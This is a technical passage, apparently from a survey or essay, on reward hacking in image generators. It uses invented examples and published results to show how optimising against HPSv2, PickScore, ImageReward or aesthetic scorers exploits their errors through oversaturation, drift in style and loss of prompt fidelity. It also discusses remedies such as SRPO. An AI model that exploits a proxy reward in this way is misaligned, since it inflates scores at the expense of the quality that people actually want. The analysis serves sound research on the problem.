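$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb E_\lambda[r^*] = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r^*,e), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb E_\lambda[e] = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(e) + \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r^*,e).$$

The subscript means that the variances and covariances are computed over images from the current tilt. The two rates add up to the variance of the score, which is never negative, so the average score keeps rising however bad the reward model is. The average true value rises only as long as better images still tend to score higher.

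Jiao and colleagues prove that guidance raises the expected reward from any starting noise when it steers sampling toward a version of the data reweighted by the reward. The theorem requires the reward to be positive and to have a finite average but, like Tang and colleagues' result for noise optimisation, does not require it to be accurate.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, to keep the arithmetic short. Describe an image by its quality $q$, its excess saturation $s$ and an off-manifold coordinate $n$, which stands for adversarial noise. Realistic images have $n = 0$ by definition. Let

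$$r = q + s + 10n, \qquad r^* = q - 0.25\,s^2 .$$

People slightly dislike colours that are a little too strong or too weak, and dislike them more as the excess or deficit grows. The reward model adds one point for every unit of saturation, without limit, and ten points for every unit of invisible noise.

The gradient of the score is $(1, 1, 10)$. Its squared length is 102, and the noise direction accounts for 100 of that, or 98%. Starting from $q = s = n = 0$, a step of length 1 along this gradient raises the score by 10.1 and the true value by less than 0.1. Projection onto realistic images removes $n$ and leaves $(1, 1)$. A step of the same length then raises the score by 1.4 and the true value by 0.58, six times as much as before. Projection clearly helps, but half of the remaining squared gradient lies in saturation, which no rule about $n$ can remove.

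Now consider the whole distribution. Suppose that $q$ and $s$ are independent standard normal variables among the generator's ordinary images. Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{\lambda q}$ moves its mean to $\lambda$ and leaves its spread alone, and the same holds for $s$. The average score is then $2\lambda$, the KL divergence from the original model is $\lambda^2$, and the average true value is

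$$\mathbb E_\lambda[r^*] = \lambda - 0.25\,(1+\lambda^2).$$

The last column of the table gives the highest average true value that any distribution could reach at the same KL divergence. Tilting by $r^*$ instead of $r$ would achieve this value.

| $\lambda$ | KL (nats) | Average score | Average true value | Best possible at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
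| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.50 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | −0.25 | 5.54 |

Every image in the table is realistic. True value peaks at $\lambda = 2$ and returns to its starting level at $\lambda = 4$, while the score rises at a constant rate.

People preferred the results of *MIRA*, which limits how far the distribution of images shifts, in 80.3% of direct comparisons with leading methods, such as the noise optimisation of Tang and colleagues. The table is consistent with this benefit, since cutting the divergence from 16 nats to 4 raises the average true value from −0.25 to 0.75. But a divergence of 4 nats in the right direction would have given an average true value of 2.67.

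The turning point depends heavily on how much the generator varies the overvalued feature. True value would start to fall at $\lambda = 32$ if saturation had half the standard deviation, and at $\lambda = 1/8$ if it had twice the standard deviation. The same reward model can therefore be fairly safe with one generator or prompt and harmful with another.

A stricter realism constraint might allow only probable images, which in the example means $q^2 + s^2 \le R^2$ for some radius $R$. For any $R$, the highest-scoring allowed image has $q = s = R/\sqrt2$, whereas the best allowed image has $q = R$ and $s = 0$.

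| $R$ | Ordinary images excluded | Highest score allowed | True value of that image | Best true value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 2.83 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 3,000 | 5.66 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 in 66 million | 8.49 | −0.26 | 6 |

A tight density limit bounds the damage. At $R = 2$, the highest-scoring image is much better than the average ordinary one, although the limit also rejects more than an eighth of the generator's normal output. At $R = 6$, the highest-scoring image is slightly worse than average. The search moves in the same direction at every radius, adding one unit of saturation for each unit of quality, so a density limit reduces how far the search goes but doesn't correct its direction.

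### Guidance that overshoots the tilt

Practical methods only approximate sampling from the tilted distribution, and reward guidance can do worse than the first table suggests. At each step, exact guidance needs the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over all the clean images that could have produced the current noisy image. Most implementations estimate this average from one or a few possible clean images. Dandapanthula and Boffi worked out the consequences for Gaussian data and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target point.

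When $\lambda$ times the variance of the data equals 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two-thirds of the way to the target and cuts the variance to a third. Guidance from a single estimate moves the mean 108% of the way and cuts the variance to 14%. Using more estimates helps only slowly, because the change they can make grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of their number. The proposed remedy is to reduce $\lambda$ during sampling according to a fixed formula, which requires no extra computation.

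They also tried this on the generator FLUX.1 with a reward for blueness. Ordinary guidance produced a flat blue picture without the artist or the candles that the prompt asked for. With the reduced $\lambda$, the picture was very blue but kept both. These results come from example images judged by eye.

Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that reward hacking arises from the approximation even with very simple rewards. Their result explains why guided images can collapse further than the objective requires. However, they judge success against the exact tilt, which in the invented example is no better than leaving the generator alone at $\lambda = 4$ and worse at higher $\lambda$. Better sampling would remove the overshoot but leave the factor $e^{\lambda e}$.

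### Two forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the causal form, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. In the adversarial form, another agent with different aims exploits the proxy. Selecting for high scores is enough to produce the other two, the regressional and extremal forms, and both appear in the example.

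**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure. If the example had no penalty on saturation, the true value would be $q$, and $s$ would be noise of this kind. Images with a score of 4 would then have an average quality of 2, with the other half of the score coming from $s$. Stronger optimisation would still improve the pictures.

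**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen when the proxy has learned a simplified relationship that is accurate enough over the range of its data. For example, the penalty $0.25s^2$ subtracts at most a quarter of a point for saturation between −1 and 1, where about two-thirds of ordinary images lie, but four points at $s = 4$.

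Ordinary tests would give little warning. The invented score picks the better of two random images from the original generator about 75% of the time, slightly above the accuracy measured for HPS. Its accuracy falls to about 50% for two images from the tilt at $\lambda = 2$, and to 40%, which is below chance, at $\lambda = 4$.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal form in terms of typicality: typical outputs avoid it, and optimising too hard leaves the typical range. Off-manifold exploitation is the clearest case, since adversarial noise looks nothing like the training data. A realism constraint would turn the extremal problem into the milder regressional one only if every realistic image were also typical. In the example, a picture with $s = 4$ is realistic, but the original generator would produce an image at least that saturated only about once in 30,000 tries. The relationship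 between score and value can therefore break down well inside the image manifold.

The causal form may explain why a reward model would learn to value colour at all. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example about text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. They expect this to behave much like the regressional form. Saturation could work the same way if skilled photographers tend to produce richly coloured pictures, because adding colour to a dull photograph does not add the skill.

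### Realistic errors in image classifiers

The same distinction appeared earlier in research on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested whether such examples leave the manifold. So that they would know the manifold exactly, they built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. When they took an ordinary adversarial example and searched for the nearest image this process could generate, they almost always got the original letter back, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

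They then attacked the classifier along the manifold. An encoder turned the image into a short code, the attack changed the code to raise the classifier's error, and a decoder turned the result back into an image. Each class had its own encoder and decoder, which kept the true label fixed. These attacks changed recognisable content, for instance by removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

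Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the classifiers made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks succeeded almost as often as before. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a classifier makes on new images without any attack.

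Applied to reward models, this suggests that on-manifold exploitation finds ordinary prediction errors. Better preference data should then reduce it, but making the model resistant to invisible pixel changes should not. This is an analogy, since the experiments included no reward models. For every dataset except the letters, the manifold was an approximation learned by a generative model. The link was weaker on pictures of clothing, and most of the on-manifold examples of faces did not look very realistic. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that these experiments and earlier ones used synthetic data and small datasets. Preference data can also carry a bias from who voted or what they were asked, which more votes of the same kind would not remove, whereas a handwritten 8 has a correct label.

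Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found that on-manifold attacks on real images succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, even against classifiers with adversarial training. They also proved, for synthetic data, that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and does not address on-manifold ones. Stutz and colleagues had found on-manifold examples much harder to produce, so which kind is more dangerous seems to depend on how researchers approximate the manifold. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) instead classifies directions by how much the data vary along them, which makes the difference between on-manifold and off-manifold a matter of degree.

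### Errors that testing does not find

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), studied a problem whose data manifold is known exactly. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point came from made no errors on 20 million new ones.

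The researchers then searched for errors by following the gradient, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were therefore close to typical data but too rare for random sampling to find.

A theorem explains how both can be true. If a model classifies a share $P$ of the inner sphere correctly, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

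$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(P)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this is about 0.1. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever pole one chooses, so even a small cap of errors around a pole extends almost to the equator and comes near most points.

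A simpler network in the same study shows how such errors escape notice. It had one coefficient for each of the 500 dimensions, and it would make no errors only if every coefficient fell within a certain range. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were out of range. Their effects cancelled out on typical points, so the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. Preference training also minimises an average loss, but an optimiser searches for images with extreme scores.

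The theorem depends on the spheres, and its authors doubted that it carries over directly to real images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An actual network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry did not force them to be that close. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the geometric effect from samples of real datasets and found that it was not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. With a sharper estimate, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) concluded that it should not be considered the main cause on the image benchmarks tested. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that limits on robustness depend on the labels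 as well as on the shape of the data.

These challenges are about how widely the theorem applies. The experiment still shows that a model can pass an enormous test on realistic data and have errors that a search confined to the same data can find. The result also depends on the strength of the search, since best-of-N with 20 million samples would probably have found nothing to exploit, while a gradient search along the surface found errors.

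### When the harm stays small

Weak optimisation usually helps. As $\lambda$ increases from 0, the average true value initially rises if score and value are positively correlated among ordinary images, which is a modest requirement. In the invented example, $\lambda = 1$ achieves three-quarters of the possible gain with a quarter of the KL divergence needed to reach the peak.

Real training runs can follow a similar course. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and PickScore, an independent check, rose together at first. With longer training, PickScore stalled or fell. The generator had begun to add people the prompt did not mention and to drift toward an anime style when the prompt did not call for a photograph. The researchers identified both patterns by eye, and neither requires an unrealistic picture. PickScore has errors of its own, so the point where it stalls is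 only a rough guide to when to stop training.

The harm also stays small when the errors depend little on anything the generator can vary. An error that depends only on $n$ disappears once $n$ is fixed at zero. If an error varies among realistic images but is independent of the true value, the covariance in the growth formula is zero at every $\lambda$. True value then rises just as it would under a perfect score, although part of the KL divergence goes toward raising the error.

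Prompts differ in how much the generator can improve its images, and once real improvements run out, the reward can rise only through the reward model's errors. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* drew 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest reachable rewards varied by prompt. It argues that training the generator toward the same high target on every prompt causes reward hacking on some of them.

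Very large errors are a separate danger, even if they are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, with long tails favouring harm. When errors have a long tail, the highest scores tend to come from images with enormous errors instead of exceptional quality. Testing a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs reveals almost nothing about that tail, because images with enormous errors hardly ever appear in the test.

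## Choosing the best of many unaltered samples

Best-of-N sampling isolates on-manifold exploitation better than any other method, because the image it selects is an unaltered sample and therefore realistic by construction. If selecting by a score makes the images worse in some respect, the cause can't be adversarial noise added by an optimiser.

### Ninety-six tries on FLUX.1-dev

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched for better images from FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters. They compared three search algorithms:

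- Random search is plain best-of-N.
- Zero-order search starts from one random noise vector, tries a few others near it, moves to the one whose image scores highest, and repeats.
- Search over paths denoises a few images partway, adds fresh noise to each in several ways, denoises them a little further, and keeps those with the best predicted clean images. It repeats this until the images are finished.

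Only random search chooses among fully independent, ordinary samples. The other two methods search locally, since each round stays close to the results of the previous one.

Ma and colleagues used four scoring models, which they call verifiers: the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward, and an ensemble that picks the image with the best average rank under the other three. They ran the search with 96 candidates for each of the 200 varied prompts in DrawBench. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, acting as a separate judge, marked each chosen image out of 100 for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. The last column gives Gemini's overall mark.

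| Random search by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by aesthetic score raised that score by 0.59 and lowered CLIPScore slightly, while selecting by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore and lowered the aesthetic score. Ma and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic predictor, which isn't given the prompt, often gives high scores to highly stylised images that depart from the prompt.

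CLIPScore is itself a reward model with known weaknesses, so a drop of 0.02 is weak evidence of harm. T2I-CompBench tests for harm more directly, using a question-answering model to check whether objects have the requested colour, shape and texture, and an object detector to check their positions and numbers. With 64 candidates per image, selecting by aesthetic score lowered texture accuracy from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.736. FLUX.1-dev could therefore produce the right textures within 64 tries, but the images with the highest aesthetic scores had them less often than images taken at random.

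Ma and colleagues call this kind of overfitting to a scorer's bias "verifier hacking". They first used the term for a loss of variety in images from a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. They kept the images that a classifier recognised most confidently. With more search, individual images improved, but the set became less varied and its FID eventually got worse. A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot reward variety. With text prompts, the symptom is instead that one desirable quality improves at the expense of another.

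### The case that selection helped

Gemini rated images selected by aesthetic score 1.75 points higher than unselected ones, but this was the smallest gain among the four selection scores.

Gemini's mark may also be biased towards some of the same qualities as the aesthetic predictor's score. The published breakdown is for the ensemble, where 64 rounds of search raised originality from 67.6 to 75.4 and emotional resonance from 74.0 to 79.3. Both criteria could favour stylised pictures, and together they make up two-fifths of the mark. Accuracy to the prompt also rose, from 89.4 to 93.8. Visual quality barely changed (93.0 to 93.6) and internal consistency stayed at 97.0, as expected if the search changed which picture was chosen but not how well the generator drew it. No people rated the images, so it is unknown whether viewers would have preferred the aesthetic predictor's selections.

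### How weak the pressure was

Best-of-N has a known ceiling on how far it can move the distribution of images. Rank all the images a generator might produce for a prompt by their score, and let $u$ be the share of them that a given image beats. For an ordinary image, $u$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ falls below $u$ only if all $N$ images do, which has probability $u^N$, so its density is $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence from the original model is then

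$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For 96 candidates this is 3.57 nats.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large $N$ is. The gap is negligible when the model almost never produces the same output twice, which is the case for images. Beirami and colleagues note that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs, like those of diffusion models.

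The density $N u^{N-1}$ never exceeds $N$, so best-of-96 makes no image more than 96 times as common as it was, but the winner still outscores a fresh sample 96 times out of 97. In the previous section's invented example, true value peaked at 4 nats and returned to its starting level at 16. Best-of-N would need about 24 million images per prompt to reach 16 nats. Everyday use involves far less selection. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) tests selection from two, four or six images as realistic sample counts, which correspond to between 0.2 and 1.0 nats.

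The effect was small partly because the pressure was weak and partly because the aesthetic score and the fit to the prompt conflict only slightly among ordinary images. The DrawBench results allow a rough estimate of that conflict. If the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 96 images lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and selecting by score A changes score B by the correlation between them multiplied by the gain from selecting by B directly. Selecting by aesthetic score changed CLIPScore by −0.02, while selecting by CLIPScore itself raised it by 0.11, so the correlation is about −0.18. Selecting by CLIPScore changed the aesthetic score by −0.11, while selecting by the aesthetic score itself raised it by 0.59, so the correlation is about −0.19. The close agreement is partly luck, since CLIPScore's rounding alone allows anything from about −0.1 to −0.3.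 For the aesthetic score and ImageReward, both estimates are 0.03, so those two scores were almost unrelated.

If two scores have a correlation of −0.2, raising one by 2.5 standard deviations lowers the other by half a standard deviation, which is easy to miss in any single picture.

### The best of 195 from another kind of generator

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, repeated the test with Infinity-2B. This generator builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine, choosing discrete tokens at each stage instead of removing noise. The ceiling for the best of 195 samples is 4.3 nats. The table compares the results on T2I-CompBench with those for FLUX.1-dev.

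| Requested feature | FLUX: none | FLUX: aesthetic | FLUX: ImageReward | Infinity: none | Infinity: aesthetic | Infinity: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.830 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Shape | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Texture | 0.629 | 0.583 | 0.736 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Position | 0.243 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Number | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.679 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
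| Complex scenes | 0.360 | 0.347 | 0.381 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The loss in texture appeared with both generators, so it is probably not due to chance. Position accuracy rose with one generator and fell with the other, so neither change is good evidence of an effect. Aesthetic selection gave no clear gain in any category with either generator. A stronger scorer did much better with the same number of images. Selecting with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check images against prompts, raised position accuracy on Infinity from 0.26 to 0.36.

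For the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the image that the aesthetic predictor scored highest out of 390 was attractive but had no ring. The other scorers' top images fitted the prompt but had badly drawn hands. Both faults occur in the generator's ordinary output, and the scorer used determined which one the user would see.

Using 500 images for each DrawBench prompt, Riise and colleagues also found that the best score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying that number by the same factor. The side effects levelled off sooner. Aesthetic selection lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.68 with 54 candidates and to 0.67 with 390. ImageReward fell from 0.94 to 0.88 and then to 0.87, whereas on FLUX.1-dev it had risen slightly.

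### Local search and stronger search

On DrawBench, the local methods raised the aesthetic score a little less than random search did, to 6.33 for zero-order search and 6.31 for search over paths. Their CLIPScores were 0.69 and 0.70, respectively. Ma and colleagues explain that random search draws from the whole space of noise and so quickly finds images that suit the scorer's bias, while a local search must gradually improve a mediocre starting point. The Gemini scores were also slightly lower, at 85.90 and 85.86, so local search slowed the benefit as well as the harm. Only the small steps of local search protect it against bias. When Ma and colleagues enlarged the steps in the ImageNet experiment, zero-order search also began to lose variety.

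Newer methods search much harder. *Spectral Evolution Search* changes only the coarse structure of the starting noise, which is about one in 256 of its values at the default setting, and repeatedly shifts the search toward the noise whose images scored best. With 200 scored images per prompt on FLUX.1-dev, it raised the aesthetic score from 6.19 to 7.03, compared with 6.80 for best-of-N, 6.57 for zero-order search and 6.45 for search over paths. The paper reports that scores from other reward models generally held up or improved, and presents this as evidence of better images rather than reward hacking.

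The agreement makes adversarial noise unlikely, but the reward models could still share a stylistic preference, since palette, lighting and composition are all coarse features that the search can change. The paper's researchers deliberately varied the preference by asking a vision-language model to score images as a photographer, an artist, a scientific researcher or a designer would, and the search produced images that matched it. For the same prompts, the scientific researcher's criteria led to pictures without background clutter and the photographer's to stronger contrast between light and shadow.

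Infinity also allows stronger search because one can select at every stage. In the greedy version, Riise and colleagues generated 15 complete images at each of the 13 stages and kept that stage's tokens from the best one. This also takes 195 images, but each selection can add up to 1.8 nats, so the ceiling rises from 4.3 nats to about 23. The aesthetic score reached 7.38, compared with 7.08 for best-of-195. Beam search, which carries several partial images forward, reached 7.75 with 390 images.

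The extra pressure did no further damage on these measures. At 7.75, CLIPScore was 0.67, the same as for best-of-390, and ImageReward was 0.95, about where it started. *NoiseTilt* (2026) reports similar results for its method, which had the highest aesthetic scores of those compared and also led on ImageReward and HPSv2, while matching the prompt about as well as the others. A stronger search does not always do more harm, at least as measured by other reward models.

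How a method uses the reward also matters. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used ImageReward to improve images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Generating five images and keeping the best four raised the average ImageReward score from about 0 to 0.18 and accuracy on GenEval from 0.426 to 0.453. Universal Guidance, a gradient-based method, raised ImageReward to 0.33, but GenEval accuracy fell to 0.355. The paper's own method, which pulls all the candidates toward the most promising one during sampling, reached 0.51 on both. The reward model and generator were the same throughout, so the drop in GenEval accuracy under Universal Guidance must come from the way it applied the gradient.

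According to *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026), two methods that optimise images during generation, including the noise optimisation of Tang and colleagues, reached aesthetic scores of about 7.7 with "very poor images". Beam search on Infinity reached the same score while ImageReward stayed at its usual level. The comparison is loose because the tasks and generators differed.

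## Drift in colour, exposure and style

Picking among finished samples shifts colour and style only slightly, but training a generator on a reward can shift them much further. Shen and colleagues report biases towards reddish tones for HPSv2, purple for PickScore and overexposure for ImageReward, but only in one sentence of their introduction and without measurements. In their experiments, they test for excess saturation, smoothness and missing detail, but not for a particular hue.

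### What other experiments found

Other researchers have trained generators on the same reward models. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (2024) trained a fast generator to imitate a slower one while raising a reward, with an extremely high weight on the reward. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, fine-tuned a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. *Follow-Your-Preference++* trained two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, which fill in a masked part of a picture.

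| Reward model | *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* | Ba and colleagues | *Follow-Your-Preference++* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 or v2.1 | more saturated, objects repeated | different tone, little added detail | bright, vivid, full of detail |
| PickScore | muted colours | more detail, distorted style and colour | dim, muted, little detail |
| ImageReward | fine-grained noise | almost no change | no colour bias reported |

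Two of the three works found stronger colours under HPSv2 and muted colours under PickScore. None of the three mentions purple. Their findings conflict on whether PickScore adds or removes detail.

*Follow-Your-Preference++* measured the colour shift by having GPT-4 rate the results. BrushNet's colour rating was 81.3 after training on HPSv2 preferences and 70.6 after training on PickScore preferences. For FLUX.1 Fill the ratings were 71.0 and 69.8, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the generator. The comparison omits the generators before preference training, so it is hard to tell whether PickScore mutes colours or just intensifies them less than HPSv2 does.

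GPT-4 also rated 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training data. In HPSv2's data, the winning images scored 4.1 points higher on colour than the losing ones. HPSv2 may therefore have learned a real preference of its annotators, which training then exaggerated. In PickScore's data the difference was −0.2, too small to explain a strong preference for muted colours.

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, provide the best evidence on how ImageReward affects exposure. They used ImageReward to fine-tune generators trained on ImageNet photographs, with a KL penalty and reward weights of 1, 10 and 40. They compared the brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness of the outputs with those of real ImageNet images. At higher weights the outputs became noticeably brighter and whiter, even though the penalty was active throughout.

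Some pictures became better formed as they became brighter. At low weights, one generator drew a dog with a malformed face and another drew a scorpion with a shell-like body. Higher weights corrected some of these errors. A general move away from realistic images would not explain why the pictures became both brighter and better formed. Training on ImageReward caused less brightening when the researchers had first trained the generators to match real images more closely.

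### Why a reward model might prefer plain images

Ba and colleagues offer an explanation for smooth, sparse pictures. They treat CLIP's similarity between an image $v$ and a text $t$ as roughly

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}},$$

where $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ is what the image shares with it, and $I(v|t)$ is whatever else the image contains, such as texture and atmosphere. Extra detail increases the denominator. Suppose a richer picture raises the shared information from 4 to 4.2 units and the rest from 12 to 21. The score then falls by 16%, although the picture matches the prompt slightly better.

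This is a heuristic, since CLIP computes the similarity of two vectors, not a quantity of information. To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model write richer prompts, generated images from them, and labelled these images as better than the ones people had chosen for the original prompts. CLIP scored the new image higher only 52.8% of the time and ImageReward 58.0%, but HPSv2 did so 71.6% of the time and PickScore 75.4%. Any general bias against detail therefore seems weak in HPSv2 and PickScore, the models researchers most often blame for smooth images.

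### Higher scores and fewer realistic pictures

Shen and colleagues used several methods to train FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, as the reward. ReFL stops sampling partway, predicts the clean image in one step and backpropagates the reward's gradient through that step. DRaFT-LV backpropagates the gradient through the end of sampling. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning. It generates a group of images for each prompt and trains the model to favour those that score above the group's average.

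Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the human evaluation of 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The last two columns give the percentage of images rated "excellent".

| Training | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
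| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 40.5 |

The last two methods are the researchers' own. ReFL and DanceGRPO raised the score, but the share of images with excellent realism fell by about a third. DRaFT-LV raised the score by nearly as much without any loss of realism. GenEval accuracy fell under every method, most under DanceGRPO.

The realism ratings do not separate on-manifold from off-manifold failures. Annotators took off a level for oily surfaces or over-saturated colours, but also for deformed objects, misspelled text and unnatural highlights along edges. DanceGRPO's sample pictures have excessive gloss and bright edges, which suggests that style caused at least part of the decline.

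Xue and colleagues obtained much larger score increases in their own tests of DanceGRPO:

| Generator | Reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
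| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training on HPSv2.1 alone improved every measure for the older generator but made FLUX.1-dev worse at following prompts. FLUX.1-dev, the stronger generator, had fewer real faults left to correct, so more of its gain in reward probably came from exploiting the reward model's errors.

Xue and colleagues describe the images from FLUX.1-dev after training as brighter and more detailed, and note that training on HPSv2.1 alone tends to produce an unnatural, "oily" look. The trained model also tended to produce similar pictures from different starting noise. The researchers left out the KL penalty by default because it made little difference in their tests. Artists still preferred the trained model's images to the originals on a set of 240 prompts, so reward training can be worthwhile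 even when it causes drift.

### Scoring one image under two descriptions

SRPO, the remedy from Shen and colleagues, compares the reward model's scores for the same image under two opposed descriptions. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a clean image and add noise that the method keeps on record.
2. Let the generator remove a small part of the noise, and use the record to subtract the rest. This gives a clear image to score even at early, very noisy stages.
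3. Score that image with HPSv2.1 twice, once with "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and once with "CG Render", meaning computer graphics.
4. Train the generator to raise the first score relative to the second.

HPSv2.1 scores an image by multiplying its vector $f(x)$ with the text's vector. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the vectors for the two extended prompts, the new reward in its simplest form is

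$$r(x) = f(x)\cdot C_1 - f(x)\cdot C_2 = f(x)\cdot(C_1-C_2).$$

If a reddish tint adds 0.02 to the score under both descriptions, the subtraction removes its effect. If the tint adds more under "CG Render" than under "Realistic photo", the new reward penalises it. A bias remains whenever HPSv2.1 incorrectly represents how realistic photographs differ from computer graphics.

The full method gives the two scores adjustable weights and applies them at different noise levels. Subtracting one score directly from the other gave slightly less realism and texture, but the results were still competitive. Steps 1 and 2 alone make up Direct-Align. People rated only 5.9% of its images excellent for realism, compared with 38.9% for SRPO, so the paired descriptions account for most of the improvement. The HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289 and did not reflect the large improvement that people saw.

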